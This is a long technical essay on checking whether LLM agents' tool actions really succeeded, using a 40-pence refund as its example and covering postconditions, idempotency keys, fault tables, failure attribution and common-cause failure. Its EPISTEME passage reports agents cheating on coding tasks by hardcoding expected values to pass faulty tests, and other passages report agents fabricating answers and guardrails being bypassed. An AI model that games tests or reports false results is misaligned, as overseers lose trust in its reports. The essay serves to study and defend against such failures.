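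The researchers planted the alterations with their own script, which may make them easier to catch than someone else's. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. Its system tests agents in software that changes while they work, and checks each result against archived pages, access logs and final states. The system caught 16 of 19 corrupted insurance cases that Kadu and colleagues built themselves. When they had an outside AI agent design and generate new cases, the system caught 14 of 20 insurance cases and 11 of 19 clinic bookings. Simple log checks caught only 4 of these 39. The system accepted 12 of the 39 as clean and rejected 3 of 16 valid records. Kadu and colleagues dispute 19 of the outside agent's expected verdicts, so the true figures may be better. Their checks also differ from two-way matching, but a similar drop wouldn't be surprising if outsiders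 designed the alterations for Dai and colleagues' method.

Both checks would also pass the record of the 40-pence refund, because it accurately describes a refund of the wrong amount.

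## Checking that an action changed what it should have changed

To catch a refund of the wrong amount, a checker needs an expectation that doesn't come from the run's own records. It can work out beforehand what the payments service should contain after the refund, then read the service and compare. This expectation is a postcondition: what must be true of the environment after an action if the action worked. For the broken item, it might have three parts:

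- The service has exactly one new refund against this payment.
- The amount is 4000 pence.
- The status is "pending" or "succeeded".

The expected amount, 4000 pence, has to come from the employee's instruction. A checker that copied the amount from the agent's tool call would compare 40 pence with 40 pence and pass the refund. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* has this weakness in one of its examples, where the postcondition for an invoice compares the stored amount with the amount in the agent's call. Such a check can detect when a service does something other than what the agent requested, but it can't detect when the agent requested the wrong thing.

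### True, false and unknown

A postcondition verifier reads the state and checks whether the postcondition holds. Because it only reads, it can run many times without doing harm. In *Verified Tool Calls*, the verifier returns true, false or unknown.

The third answer, "unknown", is necessary because many services update late. A large database often keeps several copies of its data, and a read just after a write may reach a copy that hasn't received the change. If the verifier finds no refund, either the refund failed or the copy is out of date. A verifier limited to "true" and "false" would probably return "false", and the harness would issue the refund again. When a service guarantees a maximum delay, the verifier can return "false" if the refund is still missing after that time. Without such a guarantee, a missing refund becomes stronger evidence of failure over time but never proves it.

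The verifier also has to check every part of the postcondition. An interrupted action can leave a record with no amount, and a verifier that only checks that the record exists would accept it. Someone has to write the postcondition for each kind of task, because a tool call doesn't include its purpose.

### A timeout on the refund

The doubled refund described earlier can happen even if the model requests the correct 4000 pence:

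1. The harness sends the request, and the service refunds 40 pounds.
2. The connection breaks before the reply reaches the harness.
3. After 30 seconds, the harness gives up and returns "timeout" to the model.
4. The model, or an automatic retry in the harness, sends the request again, and the customer receives 80 pounds.

The model would get the same "timeout" if the request had never reached the service. In that case it should retry, because stopping would leave the customer without the money. As Wang (2026) argues in *Callability Is Not Operability*, no amount of reasoning can guarantee the right choice when two situations look identical to the model but require different actions.

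Reading the refunds back from the service can tell the two situations apart. An idempotency key makes a retry safe in both. This key is a label that the harness attaches to the request, and a service that supports such keys carries out requests with the same key at most once. The two safeguards work together like this:

```
choose a key k for this refund and store it
send the request with key k

until the deadline:
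    if a clear reply has arrived: report it and stop
    wait, then run the verifier
        true:     report success and stop
        false:    send the request again with key k
        unknown:  continue

report "unresolved"
```

The procedure in *Verified Tool Calls* is similar, but it returns "failure" when its attempts run out, even if the verifier's last result was "unknown". Returning "unresolved" is safer for payments, because an employee who reads "failure" may issue the refund by hand when it has already gone through.

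Neither safeguard is enough alone. Without a key, the verifier might correctly find no refund while the first request is still on its way, and if the agent then retries, both requests go through. A key prevents the double payment but doesn't check the amount, and the agent still needs to find out whether the refund happened before telling the customer.

The choice of key matters too. In *Verified Tool Calls*, the key is a hash of the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time window. If two 40-pound items in the order had broken, their refunds could get the same key in the same window, and the service would ignore the second. If the harness crashed and recomputed the key in a later window, the retry would get a new key, and the service could pay the same refund twice. A random key for each intended refund, stored before the first request, avoids both problems.

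### How much checking before a retry helps

*Verified Tool Calls* tested one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, in a simulated environment. One task was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. At the highest fault level, 35% of calls timed out after the request was sent, and other faults delayed updates or left them incomplete. The experiment compared an agent that retried blindly without keys with one that used a verifier and keys. Each version ran each task 25 times at each fault level, for a total of 300 runs across both versions.

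| Task | Fault level | Runs with duplicates, blind retry | Runs with duplicates, check before retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 20% | 0% |
| Activate customer | Medium | 44% | 16% |
| Activate customer | High | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice | Low | 32% | 0% |
| Record invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% |
| Record invoice | High | 76% | 20% |

Only four of the six differences pass the usual 5% threshold by the paper's own p-values, although the paper describes the reduction as significant in all settings. All six differences are in the same direction, so the effect is probably real. The remaining 20% is harder to explain, because a working key should prevent duplicates. Perhaps the model sometimes issued a new call with slightly different contents, which would have received a new key.

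At the highest fault level, the checked version completed the customer task in all 25 runs, although a fifth of them had duplicates. The postcondition for this task covers only the customer's status and activation date, so a second welcome message wouldn't violate it.

In a separate run of the customer task, the version that retried without checking succeeded in about 58% of runs, the version that checked before retrying succeeded in 72%, and the version that checked but never retried succeeded in 80%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the check, and each retry is another chance for something to go wrong.

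Wang tested the safeguards separately, with Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each pair of runs used the same model, task, starting state and planned fault, and differed only in the tool's interface. When a reply was lost after the action had taken effect, an interface with idempotency and related protections cut the rate of duplicates by 56.9 percentage points across 72 pairs.

In the verification test, the tool sometimes reported success when the action had failed, or failure when it had worked. Across 144 pairs, access to a postcondition check reduced wrong final claims by 27.8 percentage points (95% interval 18 to 38). The reduction was 35.4 points for Qwen and 47.9 for DeepSeek, but zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, which received the evidence and could use it but already wrote final reports cautious enough to avoid these errors. Verification can therefore add little to a cautious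 model's reports, though caution alone doesn't show whether an action, such as a customer refund, succeeded.

These effects apply when the fault occurs. Wang triggered the faults deliberately, so the figures don't indicate how often a shop would benefit.

### Checks that don't need a postcondition for each task

Some systems look for more general signs of trouble so that nobody has to write postconditions. One sign is a command that exits normally after its prompt goes unanswered. For example, `rm -i` prompts for confirmation before deleting a file. Many harnesses close the command's input, so `rm -i` receives no answer, leaves the file in place and still returns exit status 0.

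*RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 156 commands of this kind with closed input. Eighteen returned status 0 without doing what the user had requested. Another 12 went ahead without the confirmation they normally ask for, including one that created a security key with an empty passphrase. Seven of the eight harnesses tested close the input when no terminal is attached.

Their software keeps the input open, uses system calls to find out what the program is waiting for, and tells the agent that the program is waiting for an answer. With five models from 2024, false successes fell from 34 to 9 in 225 runs, and completed tasks rose from 153 to 176. In a separate test, the software detected 85% of the waits and raised no false alarms.

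One of these models was also tested with a monitor that had learned typical outcomes from successful runs of other tasks. This setup had six false successes, the same number as closed input without a monitor, so in this test learned expectations didn't replace specific knowledge of the commands.

*EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) checks each shell command against the agent's own description of it. Before running the command, the agent must give a reason and choose one of seven types. Three types are read-only (collecting information, testing a hypothesis and verifying finished work), and the other four change something (setup, a lasting change, reverting a change and cleanup). The harness compares the files in the workspace before and after the command. If the agent declared that it was collecting information and a file changed, the declaration was false.

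The experiment used coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Two models, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3, cheated in 49 of 400 completed runs. The journal of declarations and effects exposed the cheating in 44 of the 49, but in all 44 the agent had disclosed it in its stated reason. One agent wrote that it was adding a "hardcoded lookup table of expected values". Comparing declared types with file changes revealed a contradiction in only three runs, all among the 44.

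In 33 of the cheating runs, the agent used a file-editing tool to tailor the program to the faulty tests. The harness labels every such edit a lasting change, so the agent declares nothing that could be checked against the effects. Letting the agent choose the label wouldn't help much, because the task was to edit the program and "lasting change" would have been accurate. As with the 40-pence refund, the agent took the right kind of action with the wrong content. Checking the stated reasons worked better, but it depends on the agent being willing to write down what it is doing, and agents might write less if they learned that the reasons were used to catch them.

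### Comparing an answer with the tool outputs

Kaynar and colleagues tested a substitute for reading the state back that needs fewer resources. Their test environment, RetryRealistic, has real files, databases and a local web server, and breaks a chosen tool call in one of nine ways. DeepSeek-V4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Llama 3.1 models worked on 30 tasks, in 2,100 runs with a planned fault. The agents answered correctly in 45.6% of these runs. In 17.3%, they fabricated an answer, meaning they stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact. In the rest, they admitted failure or gave no result.

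A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then acted as a monitor. It could advise the agent after a visible error, and a series of checks examined the final answer:

- If the answer contains values, code looks for them in the tool outputs and objects if none of them appears.
- If the answer contains no checkable value, the agent has to restate its result.
- If the answer is a sum, average or count, code recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved.
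- If these checks raise no objection, the second model decides whether the answer addresses the original question.

The agent could revise its answer once after an objection. Correct answers rose to 56.3% and fabricated ones fell to 10.8%. Using code for the check was important. An earlier version instead asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, and of its 118 objections, 39 were to correct answers and 46 to wrong ones.

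With the monitor, Claude Haiku's rate of fabricated answers fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its rate of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points. The monitor sometimes rejected a correct answer because its recalculation was based on a wrong interpretation of the task.

The monitor helped least with truncated data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault. If a tool returns half the rows of a table and the agent adds them up correctly, the monitor's recalculation gives the same total because it uses only the data the agent received. Counting the rows through a separate connection to the database would have shown that half were missing.

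### When the second reading isn't separate

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined ten agents on command-line tasks. The agents checked their solution in 99.5% of cases but detected only 61.4% of the wrong ones. To identify wrong solutions, the researchers found the point at which each agent first had a complete solution, recreated that state in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official test on it.

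When the agent's check reported an error, it was right 92.7% of the time. A pass was much weaker evidence, since only 51.5% of the solutions that passed were correct. These rates imply that about 31 in 100 first solutions were correct. About 28 of those 31 passed the check, but so did about 27 of the 69 wrong ones. One likely reason wrong solutions pass is that an agent that misunderstands the task also tests for the wrong result.

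A fresh attempt can be as good as a deliberate check. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, altered the output of data-analysis tools without changing the underlying tables. A tool might report the correct top revenue, 450,000 dollars, but attach it to the wrong store. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on 118 tasks in four ways:

| Method | Correct answers with altered outputs |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% |
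| Two separate attempts, keeping the second answer | 100% |
| A second run that checks the first answer | 90% |
| The same, with a checklist for both runs | 97% |

The plain second attempt did best, but checking may still be useful, because the software altered only the first suitable output and any later call could return correct data. The automatic scoring may also have scored the checking runs too low. On a sample of 20 tasks, it gave them 80%, while two human graders gave them 100%, the same as the plain second attempt.

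A control experiment separated the effect of checking earlier work from the effect of receiving new data. In each of 24 tasks on three public tables, the first run received altered data. A second run then either reviewed that work or started again without it, with each method tried twice per task. When the second run received correct data, 47 of 48 reviews and all 48 fresh attempts gave the right answer. When its data was also altered, neither method gave any right answers. Recovery in this experiment therefore depended almost entirely on whether the second run received correct data.

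In a larger test, the software could also alter later outputs. In 101 of 1,572 runs, agents checked their evidence and still adopted the wrong answer. In 78 of those 101 runs, every relevant check had also returned altered data.

Tao and Yin distinguish three kinds of independence. A second reading can avoid copying the first output, come from a new action, or draw on a different source. None of the 133 tasks in their original collection offered a different source. For the refund, querying the payments service again gives a new reading, but detecting an error in the service's own records would take a different source, such as the shop's bank statement.

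### The "no false success" theorem

In *Goal-Autopilot* (2026), Deng proves that, under three assumptions, an agent system can never falsely report success. A language model first turns the goal into a plan in which each step has an executable check. An ordinary program controls progress through the plan. If a check doesn't pass, the system eventually stops without claiming success.

Let *G* be the goal and *g₁*, …, *gₙ* the conditions that the plan checks. The assumptions are:

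- **Soundness:** if the check for *gᵢ* passes, *gᵢ* is true.
- **Enforcement:** the system reports "done" only if every check on its path ran and passed.
- **Coverage:** if *g₁*, …, *gₙ* are all true, *G* is true.

If the system reports "done", then every check passed (enforcement), so all the conditions are true (soundness), and therefore the goal is true (coverage). A check that wrongly fails can prevent the system from reporting a finished task, but it can't cause a false report of "done".

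The proof is valid, but all the difficulty lies in meeting its assumptions. Enforcement is a property of ordinary code, so a developer can test it. Soundness and coverage are harder to secure, even for the refund. A check that reads the status "succeeded" isn't a sound test of whether the customer has the money, because the refund can still fail weeks later. A plan that checks the refund but not the email doesn't cover the employee's request.

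In Deng's early tests, the checks in some plans did not cover the whole goal. A weak model wrote the plans for seven small coding tasks, and three runs ended in false success. One goal was a program called `hello.py` with a passing test, but the plan specified `hellopy.py` and left out the test. Another was a calculator that rejects malicious input, but the plan required only a function that adds two numbers. The agent satisfied every check in these plans.

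Deng then added an audit that compares the plan with the goal before work begins. It searches the plan for required file names, tests and safety conditions, and a language model looks for further omissions. In the main experiment, three models attempted 20 small coding tasks and 50 real software repairs from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark, five times each. Goal-Autopilot falsely reported success in 10 of 1,050 runs (0.95%). StateFlow, which also works through a series of states but doesn't require executed checks before it reports success, did so in 263 (25.05%).

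The lower rate came with far fewer successful runs. Goal-Autopilot actually succeeded in 80 runs (the paper's table says 85, but its percentages and totals imply 80), compared with 293 for StateFlow. These counts mean that about 89% of Goal-Autopilot's "done" reports were true, compared with 53% of StateFlow's.

Goal-Autopilot completed none of the software repairs in 750 runs. It stopped without claiming success in 745 of them and falsely reported success in the other five. Deng attributes the remaining false successes to gaps in the plans.

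In 866 of the 928 runs that stopped across both sets of tasks, the audit rejected the plan before the agent had done anything. The agent therefore took no action in at least 683 of the 750 repair runs. Of the 67 or fewer repair runs in which it did act, five ended in false success, a rate of at least 7%.

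## Locating the faulty part from the pattern of disagreements

A failed postcondition shows that the refund went wrong, but not whether the model, the harness or the payments service is at fault. Engineers who build aircraft and industrial plants have worked on the same problem since around 1970. When their instruments disagree, they have to find out which one is wrong, often while the machine is running. They do this by making several comparisons at once and seeing which ones fail, a method they call fault detection and isolation.

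Beard (1971), in *Failure Accommodation in Linear Systems Through Self-Reorganization*, designed detection filters whose error signals indicate where in a system a failure has occurred. Chow and Willsky, in *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems*, divided failure detection into generating residuals and interpreting them. Gertler (1988), in *Survey of model-based failure detection and isolation in complex plants*, reviewed the field. Beard assumed that the computer processing the data was completely reliable. That assumption isn't safe for an agent's harness, so the comparisons have to run outside it.

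### Two thermometers and a third

Suppose two thermometers hang in the same room, and one reads 23 degrees while the other reads 20. At least one is wrong, but the two readings don't show which. If a third thermometer reads 20, the one reading 23 is probably faulty, as long as only one has failed.

The same reasoning works in less obvious cases once it is written as algebra. Let *x* be the true temperature, *y* the list of readings and *f* the list of errors, with a zero for each healthy thermometer. Then

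*y* = *Cx* + *f*

The matrix *C* describes how each reading depends on the true value. For three thermometers, it is a column of three ones. Nobody knows *x*, so the readings have to be combined in a way that makes *x* drop out. This means choosing a matrix *V* with *VC* = 0, which gives

*r* = *Vy* = *VCx* + *Vf* = *Vf*

The residual *r* now depends only on the errors. For three thermometers, *V* can simply take the differences between pairs:

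```
       1  -1   0        r1 = y1 - y2 = f1 - f2
V  =   0   1  -1        r2 = y2 - y3 = f2 - f3
       1   0  -1        r3 = y1 - y3 = f1 - f3
```

Each row of *V* is a parity relation. With readings of 23, 20 and 20, the residuals are 3, 0 and 3. A fault table lists which residuals each fault makes nonzero:

| Comparison | Thermometer 1 wrong | Thermometer 2 wrong | Thermometer 3 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
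| 1 against 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 against 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 against 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A fault is detectable if its column in the table contains a 1, and isolable if no other column matches it. With only two thermometers, the table has one row and both columns contain a 1, so a fault in either thermometer can be detected but not isolated.

The last row of *V* is the sum of the other two, so it adds no information, and the columns would still differ without it. In general, *m* readings that together determine *n* unknown quantities allow *m* − *n* independent relations. Two thermometers measuring the same temperature therefore allow one relation, and three allow two.

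The condition *VC* = 0 removes the true temperature from the residual, but it also removes any error that every reading shares. If all three thermometers read 3 degrees too high, then *f* is 3 times *C*, and the residual is zero. If only thermometers 1 and 2 read 3 degrees too high, the residuals are the same as if thermometer 3 read 3 degrees too low, so trusting the majority wrongly blames thermometer 3.

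The choice of extra instrument also matters. In an example from Beard, three gyroscopes at right angles measure an aircraft's rotation, one for each axis. A fourth gyroscope parallel to the first can replace only the first, but one tilted to respond to rotation about all three axes can replace any of the original three. In the parallel case, the parity relation is (1, 0, 0, −1), and the zeros mean that faults in the second and third gyroscopes do not affect the residual. In the tilted case, it is (*a*, *b*, *c*, −1), where *a*, *b* and *c* are the fourth gyroscope's sensitivities to the three axes, so a fault in any of the four makes the residual nonzero.

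For an agent, a second copy of the harness log is like the parallel gyroscope. The account balance is more like the tilted one, because it depends on the model, the harness and the service.

### A tank with one level gauge

A known law can take the place of a duplicate sensor, which engineers call analytical redundancy. Take a tank with a base of 2 square meters, a level gauge, and flow meters on the inlet and outlet. If 0.5 cubic meters flow in and 0.3 flow out in a minute, the level must rise by 0.1 meters. For minute *k*, the residual is

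*r*(*k*) = *h*(*k*) − *h*(*k* − 1) − (*q*in − *q*out) / 2

where *h* is the level in meters and the *q* terms are the volumes that flowed in and out during that minute. If the gauge shows a rise of only 0.04 meters, the residual is −0.06.

Chow, Lou and colleagues (1984), in *Redundancy Relations and Robust Failure Detection*, bring such cases into the same algebra by putting readings from several moments into one list. After subtracting the effect of the flows, two successive gauge readings should be equal, so they play the role of two thermometers. For a system whose state changes as *x*(*k* + 1) = *Ax*(*k*) + *Bu*(*k*), where *u* is the known input, a parity relation over *p* time steps is a row *w* that satisfies

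*w* · [*C*; *CA*; *CA*²; …; *CA*ᵖ] = 0

The matrices in brackets are stacked on top of one another. They describe what the sensors would read at each step with no input.

The tank's one relation involves three instruments and the tank itself, so it can't be used to tell which of the four is faulty. Two more relations help: the flow through an open outlet depends on the level above it, and the inflow depends on the pump's speed.

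| Check | Inflow meter wrong | Outflow meter wrong | Level gauge jumps | Tank leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in level against flows | 1 | 1 | 1 for one minute, then 0 | 1 |
| Outflow against level | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Inflow against pump speed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the level gauge suddenly starts to read 10 centimeters too high, the calculated change in level is wrong for one minute. After that, both readings used to calculate the change contain the same error, which cancels. During that minute, the pattern of disagreements is the same as for a faulty outflow meter, so a checker that decides immediately may identify the wrong instrument as faulty.

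Another option is to predict all later levels from one starting level by adding up the flows. The gauge's error then stays visible, but small errors in the flow meters accumulate. Similarly, if a shop compares each day's change in its balance with that day's refunds, a missing 40 pounds shows up once. With running totals, the 40 pounds stays visible until someone corrects it, but so does every other unexplained difference.

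### Noise and unreliable relations

Real residuals are rarely zero, so each check needs a threshold. If a healthy thermometer can be off by half a degree, two healthy ones can differ by a whole degree, and the threshold should be at least that high. A thermometer that reads 1.2 degrees too high may then fail one of its two comparisons and pass the other, which gives a pattern that matches no column in the fault table. Many of the 1s in the table therefore mean only that the check may fail, so a passed check is weaker evidence than a failed one.

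The part with the largest residual isn't always the faulty one. In *Sensor Fault Detection and Isolation in Autonomous Nonlinear Systems*, Cao, Niazi and colleagues use all the sensors together to predict each reading, so one bad sensor distorts the predictions for healthy ones, whose residuals can then become the largest. They therefore look for a sudden jump in a residual. This method works less well when a fault is small and develops smoothly.

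Some relations are also more reliable than others. Chow and colleagues consider a range of possible models of a system and choose the relations whose residuals stay closest to zero across all of them. The calculation also ranks the relations from most to least reliable. They add that a less reliable relation can still be useful if it is very sensitive to a particular fault.

In *Fault Detection And Identification With Application To Advanced Vehicle Control Systems* (1997), Douglas, Chung and colleagues applied these ideas to a car with eleven monitored sensors and two actuators. Each fault produces a fixed pattern of residuals, and a second program estimates the probability that the observed pattern belongs to each known fault. They designed the system for a car traveling straight ahead at about 25 meters per second, and the patterns are clear only under normal operating conditions. A fault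 table for an agent would probably be similarly limited to one kind of task.

### A fault table for the refund

The refund has something like the tank's law, because money that reaches the customer has to leave the shop's balance, although many agent actions have no such law. Five records can each give an amount for the successful refund to the right customer. Without a fault, all five amounts are 40 pounds. Five faults would change them as follows:

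| Record | Call missing from harness log | Lost reply and double payment | Service reports success without paying | Agent reports a refund it never requested | Agent refunds the wrong customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model traffic | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Harness log | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Service log | 40 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Balance | 40 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Final report | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

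In the first column, the harness carries out the refund but leaves it out of its log. In the second, the model retries after a timeout. The model traffic and the harness log each show one failure and one success, but the service paid twice. In the last column, the agent picks the wrong customer and names that customer in its report, so none of the records shows a refund for the right customer.

Four checks compare these records in pairs:

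| Check | Call missing from harness log | Lost reply and double payment | Service reports success without paying | Agent reports a refund it never requested | Agent refunds the wrong customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1: model traffic against harness log | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c2: harness log against service log | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c3: service log against balance | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c4: final report against balance | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

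The first four faults are detectable and isolable. For example, if only c3 and c4 fail, that points to the service. The wrong customer is undetectable because the agent's mistake changes all five records by the same amount, and the checks cancel anything the records share. Comparing three thermometers that all read too high by the same amount would miss their error for the same reason.

A fifth check, comparing the employee's instruction with the model traffic, would fail for the wrong customer and for the refund the agent never requested. All five columns would then differ from one another, and none would be all zeros.

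Removing a record can have the opposite effect. Suppose the shop can't read its balance independently, so it replaces c3 and c4 with a check that compares the final report with the service log. The double payment still fails this check, but a service that reports success without paying now passes every check, because the only remaining evidence of payment comes from the service itself.

The amounts contain more information than the ones and zeros. If the harness logs a refund as successful and reports success to the model but never sends the request, c2 and c4 fail, as they do for a double payment. The sign of the residual distinguishes the two cases, because the harness log minus the service log is £40 for the unsent refund and −£40 for the double payment.

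The 40-pence refund and the refund that the agent never requested both fail only c4, with residuals of 39.60 and 40 pounds respectively. This pattern points to the model's side of the run in both cases, but distinguishing a bad request from a missing one also requires the residuals.

Check c4 is the least reliable of the four because it depends on interpreting a sentence correctly, the step Maxwell's software got wrong. But it is worth keeping because it is the only one that detects a refund the agent never requested.

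This table illustrates how the theory could apply to agents, but it has not been tested. Its columns come from reasoning about one simple refund. A developer could test them by causing each fault and recording which checks fail. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, built a tool that could help. It records a normal run, injects a fault at a chosen tool call, model call or message between agents, and produces a second trace with the same structure.

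One trial would not be enough to establish a pattern. When Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed a single model call by one second in ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software, the mean run time rose by 48.1 seconds, and the median increase was 13.9 seconds. The same delay added about one second in a simple two-agent demonstration. Ordinary variation between runs probably accounts for part of the difference, since the calculation counts all the extra time as an effect of the delay.

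### Missing records and simultaneous faults

If the service log is intact and contains no refund, its amount is zero, but if the log is lost, the amount is unknown, and so are the results of c2 and c3.

Suppose the service log is lost, c1 passes and c4 fails. Three of the five faults fit: the double payment, the service that didn't pay, and the refund that the agent never requested. Zhao's method would call the matter undecidable if no other record could settle it. But parity relations can be added together, and the sum of c2 and c3 leaves out the service log:

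(harness log − service log) + (service log − balance) = harness log − balance

This residual is −40 pounds for the double payment, 40 for the service that didn't pay, and 0 for the refund that the agent never requested. The checker can therefore tell all three faults apart without the lost record. It can't distinguish a service that didn't pay from a harness that never sent the request, because both give a residual of 40 pounds.

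A pending refund causes the same problem as the tank's level gauge. c3 and c4 fail until the money moves, so the service appears to be at fault.

Several faults at once are harder to identify. If the harness leaves the call out of its log and the service doesn't pay, all four checks fail. None of the five faults in the table causes that pattern alone, so the checker can rule out each one as the sole cause.

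Two faults can also partly cancel each other. Suppose a retry causes the service to log two refunds, but the service pays only one. The service log totals 80 pounds, while the balance and the final report both show 40, so only c2 and c3 fail. A service that accidentally logged one refund twice would produce the same pattern. The customer has the right amount in both cases, but the repairs are different.

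It is often safer for a diagnosis program to list every explanation that fits the disagreements than to pick the most likely one. The list can get long, because five possible faults have 31 combinations and ten have 1,023. Engineers usually start with single faults and consider combinations only if no single fault fits. This is reasonable when faults are rare and independent, but a shared cause can make two of them much more likely to occur together.

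### Finding the failing step in one trace

Locating agents' failures is usually called failure attribution, and research on it often starts from a single trace. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) groups the methods by how they find a suspected cause: replaying the run, analyzing dependencies between its steps, or generating queries over the trace.

The main difficulty is that an early mistake causes later ones. In an example from the survey of agent operations by Wang and colleagues, one agent changes a data format, which causes another agent's tool call to fail and then a third agent's verification to fail. All three events look abnormal, but only the format change needs repair.

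The Who&When benchmark tests whether a method can find such a cause. As *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes it, the benchmark contains 184 failed runs by two systems of cooperating agents, each with a label for the decisive error. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, define this error through a thought experiment. Correct the action at step *i* and let the rest of the run unfold from there. The decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would turn the failure into a success:

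*i*\* = min { *i* : the run succeeds after correcting step *i* }

In the 40-pence refund, this is the step where the model requests 40 instead of 4000.

Their method, EMFA, traces the flow of information backward from the point where the failure becomes visible. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. This yields at most four candidate steps, and a language model judges whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. EMFA beat the previous best accuracy for finding the faulty step by 3.45 percentage points on the benchmark's handmade systems and by 4.40 points on its automatically generated ones. Neither EMFA nor the experts who labeled the benchmark tested the corrections by rerunning the systems, so the scores measure agreement with expert judgment, and some of the labels may be wrong.

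Finding the responsible agent is easier than finding the faulty step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that an agent may act many times in a run, so a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. The size of the error also matters. In tests with a small Qwen model, *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found that most predictions were within five steps of the right one for automatically generated systems, but many were more than 30 steps off for handmade systems.

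Other methods differ in how they use the trace:

- AgenTracer trains a small model on about 2,500 failed runs. Some of these come from altering a chosen step of a run, so the researchers know which step is at fault.
- StepFinder, by Zhu (2026), in *StepFinder*, treats the trace as a sequence and scores each step without generating text. It found the failing step more accurately than methods that use language models and took 79% less time than the fastest of them.
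- *AgentTrace* (2026) turns the log into a graph. Its edges connect successive actions by one agent, messages between agents, and actions that produce data with actions that use it. It then looks for the earliest decision whose correction would have prevented the error.
- *ASCon* (2026) allows for simultaneous faults. It predicts a set of faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps and types of failure.

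TRAIL also studies how to locate problems in structured traces. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) distinguishes odd events, errors in the process and failed outcomes, and connects them in a graph. The distinction is useful because a slow tool call may be unusual without causing an error or a failure.

### How well one trace locates a tool fault

The Who&When labels concern mistakes by agents. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models locate faults in tools and connections, which are closer to the refund's problems. They ran five multi-agent applications and injected ten kinds of fault, including failed tools, corrupted outputs, misdirected calls and bypassed guardrails. They collected 250 traces from faulty runs and 25 from normal ones, removed all marks of the injection, and asked models to name the fault and where it occurred.

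| Task, from a single trace | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Name the type of fault | 24.8% |
| Name the faulty component | 31% |
| Name both correctly | 22% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored highest at identifying the type of fault. Smaller models, with up to 14 billion parameters, scored 13.6% to 19.2%, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten types. The models received shortened traces, which may have hidden some of the corrupted outputs. In one example, a step of 13,802 characters became a single line of 245. Still, these results are far too low to rely on for repairs.

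Part of the problem is that a single trace may not contain the evidence. If a call goes to the wrong tool and returns a normal-looking answer, nothing in the trace indicates which tool should have received it. Zhang and colleagues therefore also gave the models a fault-free trace of the same task. This raised the models' recognition rate for oversized responses by up to 55 percentage points and helped with some delays and misdirected calls.

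Like the tank's law, a reference run supplies an expected value, but a less precise one because agents vary. The researchers reduced this variation by having their model always choose its most likely output. Even so, a 15-second delay in passing a task from one agent to another changed the duration of that step by −3 to +26 seconds, depending on the application. The same delay in a tool call added a median of 15.0 seconds, which is much easier to detect.

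The reference run didn't solve the problem of bypassed guardrails, where the trace contains the verdict "pass" for a request that broke the rules. To detect this, a checker has to compare the request with the rules themselves. AgentPex, the software described in *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026), makes this type of comparison by extracting rules from an agent's instructions and using language models to check whether the trace follows them.

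In one example, an airline agent canceled two bookings and told the customer that refunds were on the way. The final database was correct, so the benchmark gave the agent full marks. AgentPex gave it 85 out of 100, partly because the agent never looked up the bookings again to confirm the cancellations. AgentPex also took off points for minor style issues, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean an action failed.

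All these methods depend on an accurate trace. If the harness leaves out a call, AgentTrace's graph has no node for it. A fault table built from several records can reveal that the call is missing and narrow down where the records diverged.

The trace becomes more useful when the table points to the model as the faulty part. If the instruction names one customer and the model's request names another, more copies of the request won't explain the mistake. The cause may be in an earlier step, such as a customer search that returned two people with the same name. Failure attribution is designed to find that step.

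## When records that look independent fail together

The fault table for the refund relies on its records going wrong separately. If one mistake changes two of them in the same way, the check between them passes, and the table can point to the wrong part. This is a common-cause failure, in which two components fail together because they share a part or a weakness. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky explain in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity* that redundancy protects a system when one channel breaks physically, but not when every channel contains the same design fault. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a redundant system.

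### Twenty-seven programs for one task

A natural remedy is to have different people build each component. In N-version programming, several programmers write the same program separately, all versions run on the same input, and the majority answer is used. This helps only to the extent that the versions make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in an experiment published in 1986. At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program for an anti-missile system from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

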